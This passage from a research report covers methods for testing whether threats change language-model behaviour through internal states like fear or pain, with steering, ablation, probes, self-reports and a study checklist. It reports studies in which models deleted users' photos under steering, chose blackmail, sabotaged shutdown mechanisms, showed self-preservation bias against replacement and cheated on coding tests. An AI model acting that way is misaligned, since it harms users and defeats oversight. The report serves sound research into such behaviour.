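The team later tested 100 more random directions on four of the choices that didn't promise relief. A typical direction produced the harmful choice in 5% to 21% of trials, compared with 76% to 94% for pain, and no more than five of the 100 matched pain on any choice. The difference was much less clear on five other buttons, which harmed someone but also promised to relieve the model's pain. The 32B model chose the harmful button in 44% of trials under pain and 22% under the median random direction, and 22 of the 100 directions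 produced the harmful choice at least as often as pain. Ranking pain among all 101 directions gives *p* = 23/101 ≈ 0.23.

An earlier comparison for those five buttons gave *p*-values between 0.019 and about 10⁻¹⁵. It pooled ten random directions and compared results scenario by scenario, so it tested only whether the pain direction differed from the average of those ten. To show that a concept is special, a study has to treat each direction as one observation, however many trials it runs per direction.

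Pain steering barely changed the 32B model's factual accuracy, with 138 of 200 answers correct compared with 137 without steering. The steered model also answered 99.6% of simple two-option questions correctly, while the 72B model's score on them fell from 100% to 76.5%. The 72B model's 51% rate of deleting photos is also about what random button-pressing would produce, so its results are much weaker evidence of a specific effect.

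To interpret the model's choices, Tagliabue and colleagues also asked the 32B model which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. Unsteered, it always gave opposite answers. With the pain vector, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. It also became less likely to press a button that offered free relief, pressing it in 56% of trials, compared with 86% unsteered and 81% with random vectors. They conclude that steering with the pain vector disrupts the model's avoidance of harm, but not that the model prefers harm or is trying to escape pain.

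Even this effect appears only within a narrow range of doses. At half the usual dose, most choices stayed close to the unsteered ones. At one and a half times the usual dose, the order of the buttons began to determine the choice. The share of trials in which the model deleted the photos fell from 95% to 40% when the delete button came first, and rose to 71% when it came second.

### What removal has shown so far

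The button experiments tested the effect of adding the concept. Without steering, abusive conversations never led to the choices that steering produced, so there was no effect that removing the concept could cancel.

They tested whether removing the pain direction changed ordinary replies to abuse, using 100 hostile conversations from the categories with the highest pain scores. They altered the models' weights so that no part of the network could write along that direction. In 24 of 25 models, the replies stayed essentially the same.

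The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes treated the hostility as a joke when pain vectors were removed. It did this in 17 of 100 replies with one vector removed and 26 with two removed, compared with none when nothing was removed. Removing fear, general negative emotion or a random direction had no such effect. Only one of 25 models behaved this way, so the finding needs replication.

Tagliabue and colleagues point out that the other 24 results are weak evidence against a role for pain. The models mostly agreed with the user or said that they had no human feelings, and neither reply shows obvious distress that removal could reduce. Some of the other removal methods they tried also lowered the projection by only about 40%. A removal study should therefore start from a threat that measurably changes behaviour, and should check that the projection really falls.

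The position of the edit also matters. *Centered Ablation* (2026) examines why deleting a direction at the last layer can have too little effect or make the output collapse. To measure side effects, it counts how often removing an emotion changes the most likely next word in stories about that emotion and in stories about three others. A fear vector would be a poor tool for testing fear if removing it changed predictions in sad and angry stories as often as in fearful ones.

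*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studied how fear affects the point at which a vision-language model calls a scene hazardous, and reports a specific effect from removing fear. Switching off units that respond to fear had an effect of 0.129 on the study's measure, compared with an average of less than 0.005 for 80 control knockouts. The controls switched off random units, units in the same layers, non-emotion units with similar activity, and units chosen with shuffled labels. The fear here concerns danger in a picture, so the result supports the method more than any claim about threats to the model.

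### Doses larger than a prompt produces

A steering vector can change behaviour only because it is far larger than anything the model normally computes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured this directly in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They used function vectors, which are steering vectors built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They tested a Qwen model on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and a Llama model on translating English words into Spanish.

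For each test question, the researchers wrote one prompt with correct examples and another with the same examples wrongly paired. The natural change is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the final token, which the correct examples cause without any steering. They then tried to make the model give the right answer on the wrongly paired prompt. The table compares the effects on a scale where 1 is the gain from copying in the final-token activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

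| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the effective steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect of the full vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect of the vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect of copying the correct activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The vector did almost nothing at its natural size. The enlarged version changed the answer but did not recreate the activation the model reaches when it performs the task normally. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer for each model where steering worked well, so the ratios of 77 and 26 may not be typical.

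In the last row, copying even the correct activation at a single layer and token had no effect. A natural signal may work only because it is present at several layers or tokens. If weak steering toward fear at one layer and token changes nothing, the researcher should try more layers or tokens before concluding that fear has no effect.

The same paper describes an edit that does seem to change the information a model uses to compute its answer. The researchers trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited the internal record of that state without changing the text. In one task, the model's next state matched the edited record 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the model's next state changed accordingly. Few threat studies can check an edit this way, because nobody knows the rule by which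 a threat should change an answer.

Steering strength varies widely across the emotion studies. In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities while they steered on the words describing some of them. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's score and the activities' ratings closely predicted the effect of steering with that emotion (*r* = 0.85).

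The steering strength in that experiment was 0.5, ten times the strength that produced 72% blackmail. Without steering, the "blissful" scores of the 64 activities ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosine similarities, like other scores in the paper, the activities differed along that vector by at most about 6% of an activation's length, while steering added 50%. At that strength, the model could also misread the prompt. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day. Part of the change in preference may therefore come from the model misreading the activities.

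The blackmail dose of 0.05 looks much closer to a natural change, but we can't be sure, because the paper gives the "desperate" scores for that scenario in standard deviations and the dose as a fraction of activation length. The pain experiments probably used stronger steering, since Tagliabue and colleagues chose layers for their general steering tests where the pain vector was about 60% as long as the activation.

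### Effects that depend on the model and the question

A large vector is less of a problem if only the intended direction produces the effect. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding other vectors of the same length as the function vector. In Llama, these comparison vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085, compared with 0.824 for the function vector. In Qwen, three of them had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, more than the function vector's 0.544. Two of the three came from the same task's correct and incorrect prompts, and the third was a function vector for a different task. A random vector had an effect of 0.175.

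If the researchers had compared the Qwen vector only with the random one, it would have looked specific. A fear vector could also look specific if it has a larger effect than random vectors, even when its effect is no larger than that of vectors for urgency or formality. The two models also gave different results, so a specificity test in one model does not carry over to another.

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest why a vector's effect might not match its label. Many different replies can lead to the same answer. They call the full set of these replies the answer's basin, and the set's total probability the basin's mass. They propose that vectors meant to represent correctness, safety or bias largely reflect which answer is already more probable under the model.

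Steering vectors for Gemma 3 4B were built from correct and wrong answers, using separate benchmarks for social bias and safety. Adding a vector favoured whichever answer the model already found more probable, even when that answer was wrong. Probes showed a similar pattern. A probe trained only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model found more probable, still picked the correct answer on 78% of new science questions in a Qwen 2.5 model.

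Suppose steering with a vector thought to represent fear doubles the odds of whichever answer is already more probable. This could mislead a threat study. If a model chooses the cautious option 70% of the time, steering raises this to 82%, and fear appears to make the model careful. On a task where it chooses the cautious option 30% of the time, the same vector lowers this to 18%, and fear appears to make it reckless.

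The hypothesis does not explain the strongest pain results. Without steering, the 32B model almost never chose to delete the photos, so amplifying its existing preference would have kept the rate near zero. Making its choices random would have raised the rate to about 50%, well below the 94% observed when the alternative was to delete spam. The evidence from Yu and colleagues also comes mostly from questions with a fixed list of answers, so it may not extend to an agent that plans over many steps.

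Even when steering works on average, it can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples used to build the vector differed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated the two kinds of example.

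Researchers can check the first of these properties before steering by comparing each pair's difference with the average difference. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (4, 3) average to (3.5, 3.5), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with that average. The differences (5, 0) and (0, 5) average to (2.5, 2.5), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with that average. If the differences for paraphrases of a shutdown threat have similarities as low as in the second case, their average may not represent a process they share.

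Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. A vector can therefore steer the model without being the direction the model uses, which is another reason to test a fear vector by removing it.

### Controls for a threat experiment

These controls apply to the pump prompts or to any other matched set of threatening and control prompts.

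1. **Random vectors of the same length.** With *n* random vectors, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), which is why *FearCaut-Qwen* could not get below 0.048 with 20 controls of one kind. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. A handful gives only a rough idea of the normal range. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, four random directions gave average probabilities of happy-sounding speech between 0.16 and 0.24. For removal, the control should change the activations by the same amount as the fear reset, because deleting a random direction usually removes very little.

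2. **Vectors for related concepts.** Anger, sadness, urgency, stakes and test recognition are the obvious candidates, all built by the same method and against the same baseline as fear. It is also worth including a vector for the other speaker's fear. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's reply to a plain greeting with the present speaker's fear, it wrote that it did not know what to do. With the other speaker's fear, it reassured the user. If the second vector reproduces the threat's effect better, the model may be responding to a frightened user.

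3. **Natural-size doses.** The natural dose is the average projection under the threat minus the average under the control. In the toy model from the start of this report, it is 6.4 − 1.4 = 5. The researcher should apply it at the tokens after the threat and across several layers, then repeat the test at two, five and ten times that size. If the behaviour changes only at ten times the natural dose, steering says little about what the threat did.

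4. **Unrelated tasks and swapped options.** Factual questions and simple two-option questions show whether steering has damaged the model's general ability. Swapping the order and the names of the options shows whether the vector acts on their meaning. When Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models adapted but the steering effect did not reverse. The tasks should also include some where the cautious answer is already the likely one and some where it is not, so that a vector that merely strengthens existing preferences gives itself away.

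5. **Removal under both prompts.** The researcher resets the fear direction in the shutdown threat and in the extra-work warning, and confirms at later layers that the projection has stayed at its new value. The same four measurements with a random or related direction show how much any edit would reduce the difference. If the fear reset lowers misconduct equally under both prompts, fear affects the behaviour, but the extra misconduct after the threat has another cause.

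## Combining internal measurements with behavioural ablations

A behavioural ablation can need far fewer runs than a removal test and can work on any model that returns text, so internal measurements need to provide something that ablations can't.

### The case for prompt ablations alone

A behavioural ablation directly measures how a threat changes what a model does, without a concept vector or a choice of layer. Someone needs this information to decide whether to threaten a model, or to judge whether an agent stays reliable when a user threatens it. The Wharton study, for instance, used only the models' answers to find that threats don't reliably improve accuracy.

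Researchers can also run behavioural ablations at scale on closed models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, and a developer can act on that result without knowing its cause.

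Prompt edits can narrow down causes too. Migliarini and colleagues asked models whether to replace an installed AI system, and also varied the description of its successor. Calling the successor a "competitor" raised the self-preservation bias by 5 percentage points. Calling it a fine-tuned version of the installed system lowered the bias by 8.7 points in instruct models and 16.5 points in thinking models. A general instruction to be honest, helpful and harmless had no effect beyond noise.

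*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for behavioural ablations. It introduces CHIVE, a pipeline in which an AI agent finds unexpected behaviour in a model's replies and edits the prompt to identify the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A full investigation costs about $1–2.

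Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether reading activations helps predict the effect of such edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus could also use SAE features, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never stated that one caused the other.

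Opus could guess the causes from a description of the behaviour alone in the four published cases that natural language autoencoders had helped to explain, including the case of unexpected Russian replies.

These results count only against reading activations, because the test excluded steering and removal, which change them. CHIVE is also designed for large effects. In its evaluation data, an edit counts as changing a behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moves the rate by 15 or less. The 11-point loss that GPT-5-nano once showed under threat would therefore count as no effect. Experiments on threats usually need many more runs than CHIVE's 30 per prompt, which reduces the cost advantage.

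### The case for internal evidence

Internal measurements can help because different causes can produce the same output and call for different remedies. Suppose a threat makes two models cut corners equally often, one because the threat implies that nobody will check the work, and the other because the threat activates a representation of desperation. Banning shortcuts might fix the first model, but the second might still cut corners whenever it repeatedly fails at a task, even without a threat.

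Adding the ban and seeing what happens works when the prompt edit changes one possible cause and leaves the others alone. But no edit can completely separate a threat from the information it carries, and an edit meant to make a prompt look less like a test may also change how serious the threat seems. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that internal tools matter most in such cases, and give unstated evaluation awareness as an example, but these are also the cases in which it is hardest to check whether the tools are right.

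The output also doesn't always show the process that produced it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on an impossible coding task, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the score for its "desperate" representation rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the cheating solution passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" could increase cheating while the text stayed calm, so a reader might see the cheating but not how this representation contributed to it.

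A model's stated motive may not explain its decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined the written reasoning of four models in a blackmail scenario by repeatedly removing sentences and regenerating the rest. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest type to eliminate, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Planning sentences had more effect. A self-preservation process that the model never put into words could still have affected the decision.

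### What each combination of results means

Internal measurements and behavioural ablations are most useful together. The table assumes that the researcher compares a threat with matched controls, measures a concept such as fear, then removes that concept under both the threat and control prompts. If the threat doesn't change behaviour, removal has no effect to reduce, but it may still reveal a difference between the prompts.

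| Does the threat change behaviour? | Does the concept rise beyond controls? | What does removal do? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Shrinks the effect | The concept carries part of the effect, if removing random and related directions shrinks it less |
| Yes | Yes | Leaves the effect unchanged | The concept accompanies the effect without causing it, or the model can recover the information by another route |
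| Yes | No | Shrinks the effect | The edit disrupted the model or removed an overlapping concept, or the researcher measured the score at the wrong token |
| Yes | No | Leaves the effect unchanged | Something else causes the effect, if the probe is known to be sensitive |
| No | Yes | Reveals no difference | The model represents the concept but doesn't use it on this task, or the behavioural measure is too coarse |
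| No | Yes | Reveals a difference | The threat has two opposite effects that cancel out |
| No | No | Reveals no difference | There is no detectable response, and the study should report how small a response it could have detected |
| No | No | Reveals a difference | The edit probably has side effects that differ between the prompts |

A change in a model's internals without a change in its behaviour is easy to find. In TEMPER, for example, a probe detected paraphrases that had no consistent effect on accuracy.

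Internal evidence could add most when a threat has two effects that cancel out. Suppose a threat lowers the rate of shortcuts by 5 points because it raises the stakes, but increases it by 5 points because it activates fear. The behavioural ablation shows no effect. If the researcher removes the fear activation, the threatened model's shortcut rate falls 5 points below the control's. This result matters to a developer because the two effects may not cancel out on another task, though a user who only wants to know whether to make this threat can ignore it.

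### Why a null probe result does not show absence

Four of the eight rows depend on a concept score that did not rise, which can happen for several reasons. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can fail because the information is present in a form the probe cannot read well.

The researcher may also have trained the probe to detect the wrong property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes did badly at predicting whether each square was black or white, which suggested that the model had no simple record of the board. They succeeded once researchers labelled the squares relative to the player about to move. A probe for "the Assistant is afraid" could fail in the same way if the model instead represents fear as belonging to the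 present speaker or the other speaker.

A more flexible probe is only a partial solution. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes can reveal information that linear ones miss, but that a probe able to learn almost anything may succeed because of its own flexibility. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones across six models and four kinds of social bias. It recommends treating an audit as a problem of statistical power.

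The same calculation applies to threats. If the average fear scores in two conditions differ by *d* standard deviations, a study needs about 16/*d*² independent prompts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. With 30 prompts per condition, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 0.73 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.56, takes about 400 prompts per condition.

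A null result is informative only if the probe detected an obvious case of the concept and the study reports the smallest increase in the probe's score that it could have found. Even then, the result rules out only signals at least that large, in the form the probe measures, at the layers and tokens tested.

### Why internals cannot rescue confounded prompts

If a threatening prompt differs from its control in a second way, as Usman's did by hinting that nobody was checking, the activations will reflect both differences. Suppose that in a toy model the threat shifts the activations by (3, 0) and the hint shifts them by (0, 4). The average difference in activations between the prompts is then (3, 4), which a researcher might mislabel as the threat vector.

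Scaled to length 1, this vector is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with only the threat raises the score by 1.8, while a friendly prompt with only the hint raises it by 3.2. When a prompt contains both, almost two-thirds of the increase in the supposed threat score comes from the hint. Steering with the vector adds both signals, and removing it deletes part of both, so neither intervention can show whether the threat or the hint caused the behaviour. To separate them, the researcher has to write a control prompt that contains the hint but no threat.

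Banning obvious words is not enough to prevent such problems. Barenholtz tested fixed word vectors on Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions and found that removing every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym lowered the mean AUROC by only about 0.01.

Comparing a language model with fixed word vectors can also show where the model does more than associate words. In Barenholtz's tests, word vectors separated pain from intense positive experiences only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71. Tagliabue and colleagues, however, reported that all 25 of their language models separated the two. Barenholtz expects the best evidence about the models themselves to come from steering and from prompts in which only a quantity changes. Both methods still depend on controlled prompts.

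### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher runs the four pump prompts on an open-weight model. The average fear scores at the closing full stop are 0.05 with no framing (A), 0.60 for the shutdown threat (B), 0.35 for the server threat (C) and 0.20 for the extra-work warning (D). These numbers and the ones below are invented.

B − D = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

C − D = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15

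B − C = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25

The shutdown threat raises the score by 0.40 more than the extra-work warning does. Of that difference, 0.15 also appears when the threat concerns the server, and the other 0.25 appears only when it concerns the model. Part of the 0.25 may come from the word "you", which can be tested with the fifth version, "you will be asked to try again".

The researcher then measures how often the model takes a shortcut by leaving out awkward meter readings. They run each prompt under three conditions: with no edit, with the fear direction reset to its control level, and with a random direction changed by the same amount.

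| Edit | Shutdown threat (B) | Extra-work warning (D) | Threat effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| Fear removed | 18% | 13% | 5 points |
| Random direction removed | 23% | 14% | 9 points |

Removing the fear direction reduces the threat effect from 10 points to 5, while removing a random direction reduces it only to 9. The reduction specific to fear is therefore 9 − 5 = 4 points. Since 5 points remain without the fear direction, either the threat also works in some other way or the direction captures only part of how the model represents fear.

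This looks like the first row of the outcome table, but the estimate is imprecise. It combines the four rates from the two edited conditions. With *n* independent runs per cell, its standard error is:

√[(0.23 × 0.77 + 0.14 × 0.86 + 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.13 × 0.87)/*n*]

With *n* = 400 runs per cell, the standard error is about 3.7 points. The 95% interval for the 4-point reduction is about −3 to 11, so the data are compatible with fear having no specific role. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 5,600 runs per cell, or 22,400 across the four cells. The interval would then be about 2 to 6 if the estimate stayed at 4 points.

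The 10-point behavioural effect is much easier to establish. With 400 runs per cell, it has a standard error of about 2.8 points and an interval of about 5 to 15. A study of this size could show that the threat increased shortcuts, but not that it did so through fear.

The runs should also cover many paraphrases. Using the same ones in every cell can improve precision, because differences between wordings then partly cancel.

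The shortcut rate for C would be worth measuring too. If it is also 24%, making the model the target has no visible effect on shortcuts, even though it raises the fear score.

### What self-reports add

A researcher can also ask the model whether the threat affected it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Ferrara tested whether models can report a state that a researcher has induced in them. He added Tagliabue and colleagues' pain vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 32B while they did neutral tasks. He then asked them whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. He also tested both Qwen models with Tagliabue and colleagues' adapters, which are small add-ons trained to stop the models from automatically denying feelings.

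The pain vector also changes what a model writes, so the model could identify the emotion by reading its own answer. Ferrara therefore asked the same question about the same transcript with the vector switched off. Other controls used no vector at all or random vectors scaled to disrupt the output as much as the pain vector did.

The models almost never reported pain. The two smaller models were tested in 36 combinations of model version, question wording and steering strength, with 120 trials per combination. In 35 combinations, the model never named pain. In the other, it named pain in 4 trials, compared with 3 when the vector was off. Qwen 2.5 32B did not name pain in any of its 2,880 trials.

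The information was nevertheless present just before the report, where a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when the vector was off. Ferrara also trained some of the models to report the injected emotion, using transcripts whose text was identical in every condition. After this training, those models named the emotion correctly on every held-out task.

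That training did not produce a general ability to report internal states. When models trained on six vectors were tested on five new ones, they named the new ones in at most 6% of trials with the question wording used in training. Qwen labelled sadness as pain every time. The training may therefore have taught the models to link particular vectors to labels, rather than revealing an ability they already had.

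At roughly the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, asking while the vector was still active made little difference, and models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but in the control, where the same steered model judged the tone of a neutral passage, it named pain 38.3% of the time. The 37.8% figure therefore doesn't show that Llama was reporting its own state.

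Fear, which is more relevant to threats, gave mixed results. At the highest strength, Qwen 2.5 7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself, compared with 7.5% of its judgements of the neutral passage. Sadness or fear showed a similar excess in 6 of 20 comparisons, but Ferrara did not correct for multiple testing.

The pain vector affected the model's choices even though the model did not mention pain. When Qwen 2.5 32B could either delete a user's photos or turn on a lamp, it deleted the photos in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness vector. This reproduces Tagliabue and colleagues' lamp result. In a different set of choices, the results depended heavily on button order. With the pain vector, the model deleted files in 67.3% of trials when the delete button came first and 9.4% when it came second.

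Ferrara also tested whether the pain vector responds most to harm aimed at the model. He aimed the same 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker or the user. In the late layers of all three models, harm to the coworker and the user scored higher than harm to the assistant. In the largest model, harm to the assistant scored highest in only 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones. Whether a concept rises most when the model is the target can therefore depend on the layer measured.

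These experiments used an artificial vector, whereas a threat in a prompt leaves text that the model can refer to. They also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models may report their states better. Still, the results show that a model's report that "nothing changed" is weak evidence against an internal change. The earlier finding that test-recognition probes barely predicted stated awareness also supports this.

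*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) found a closer match between a model's words and its activations. Llama 3.1 70B wrote up to 1,000 observations about its own processing. Across 50 runs, it used words like "loop" more often when the size of its activations changed less from one token to the next (*r* = 0.44). There was no clear relationship when it used the same words to describe things such as roller coasters (*r* = 0.05). However, repetitive writing could produce both more "loop" words and steadier activations. Running the finished text through the model under a different prompt would help test this.

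Self-reports are more useful when they make predictions that a researcher can check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their decision would change, and larger models were better at this. Asking models to follow a rationale made their edits more convincing to people but less faithful to the models' decisions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how prompt edits would change their behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well, so there was no sign that the models were using private information about their own internals.

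In the pump experiment, the researcher could ask the model, after it finishes the report, which sentence in the prompt affected the report, then delete that sentence and run the task again. A second model should answer the same question from the transcript alone. If the second model's answers are equally accurate, the first model's self-report provides a useful hypothesis but no evidence about its internal state.

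### Why none of this settles whether anything is felt

All these methods measure what a representation responds to and what it does. Whether a system with such representations has experiences is a separate question, which Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave open. Theories of pain differ on whether it is a felt quality, a perception of bodily damage or something else, so the same result can be relevant under one theory and irrelevant under another. Training a model to output "pain" whenever a vector is active provides no further evidence of feeling, and there is little evidence against feeling if a model outputs "nothing".

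### A checklist for published studies

A study can use every method and still not connect a framing's internal effects to its behavioural effects. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* combined matched prompts, behavioural labels, probes, a text baseline and steering. It found that presenting a user's concern as formal documentation often led models to read more into it than the user had said. But the steering vector came from the difference between restrained and interpretive responses, not between framings. Steering can therefore show that the vector affects response style, but not that the documentation framing changes responses through that vector. The following questions help find such gaps.

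1. Do the threatening and control prompts contain the same task, instructions and hints, and does at least one control match the stakes?
2. Did the researchers use many wordings, and do their error bars account for differences between them?
3. Did they score what the model did, rather than words it could have copied from the prompt?
4. Did they measure activations at a shared token after the threat and before the reply, and choose the layer on separate prompts?
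5. Does the probe beat a text-only baseline on new kinds of threat, and does it detect an obvious positive case?
6. Did they remove the same concept that the threat raised, under both prompts, and compare it with random and related directions?
7. Were there enough runs to measure the change in the threat effect, as well as the threat effect itself?
8. Do the conclusions stay within the models, layers and kinds of threat tested?
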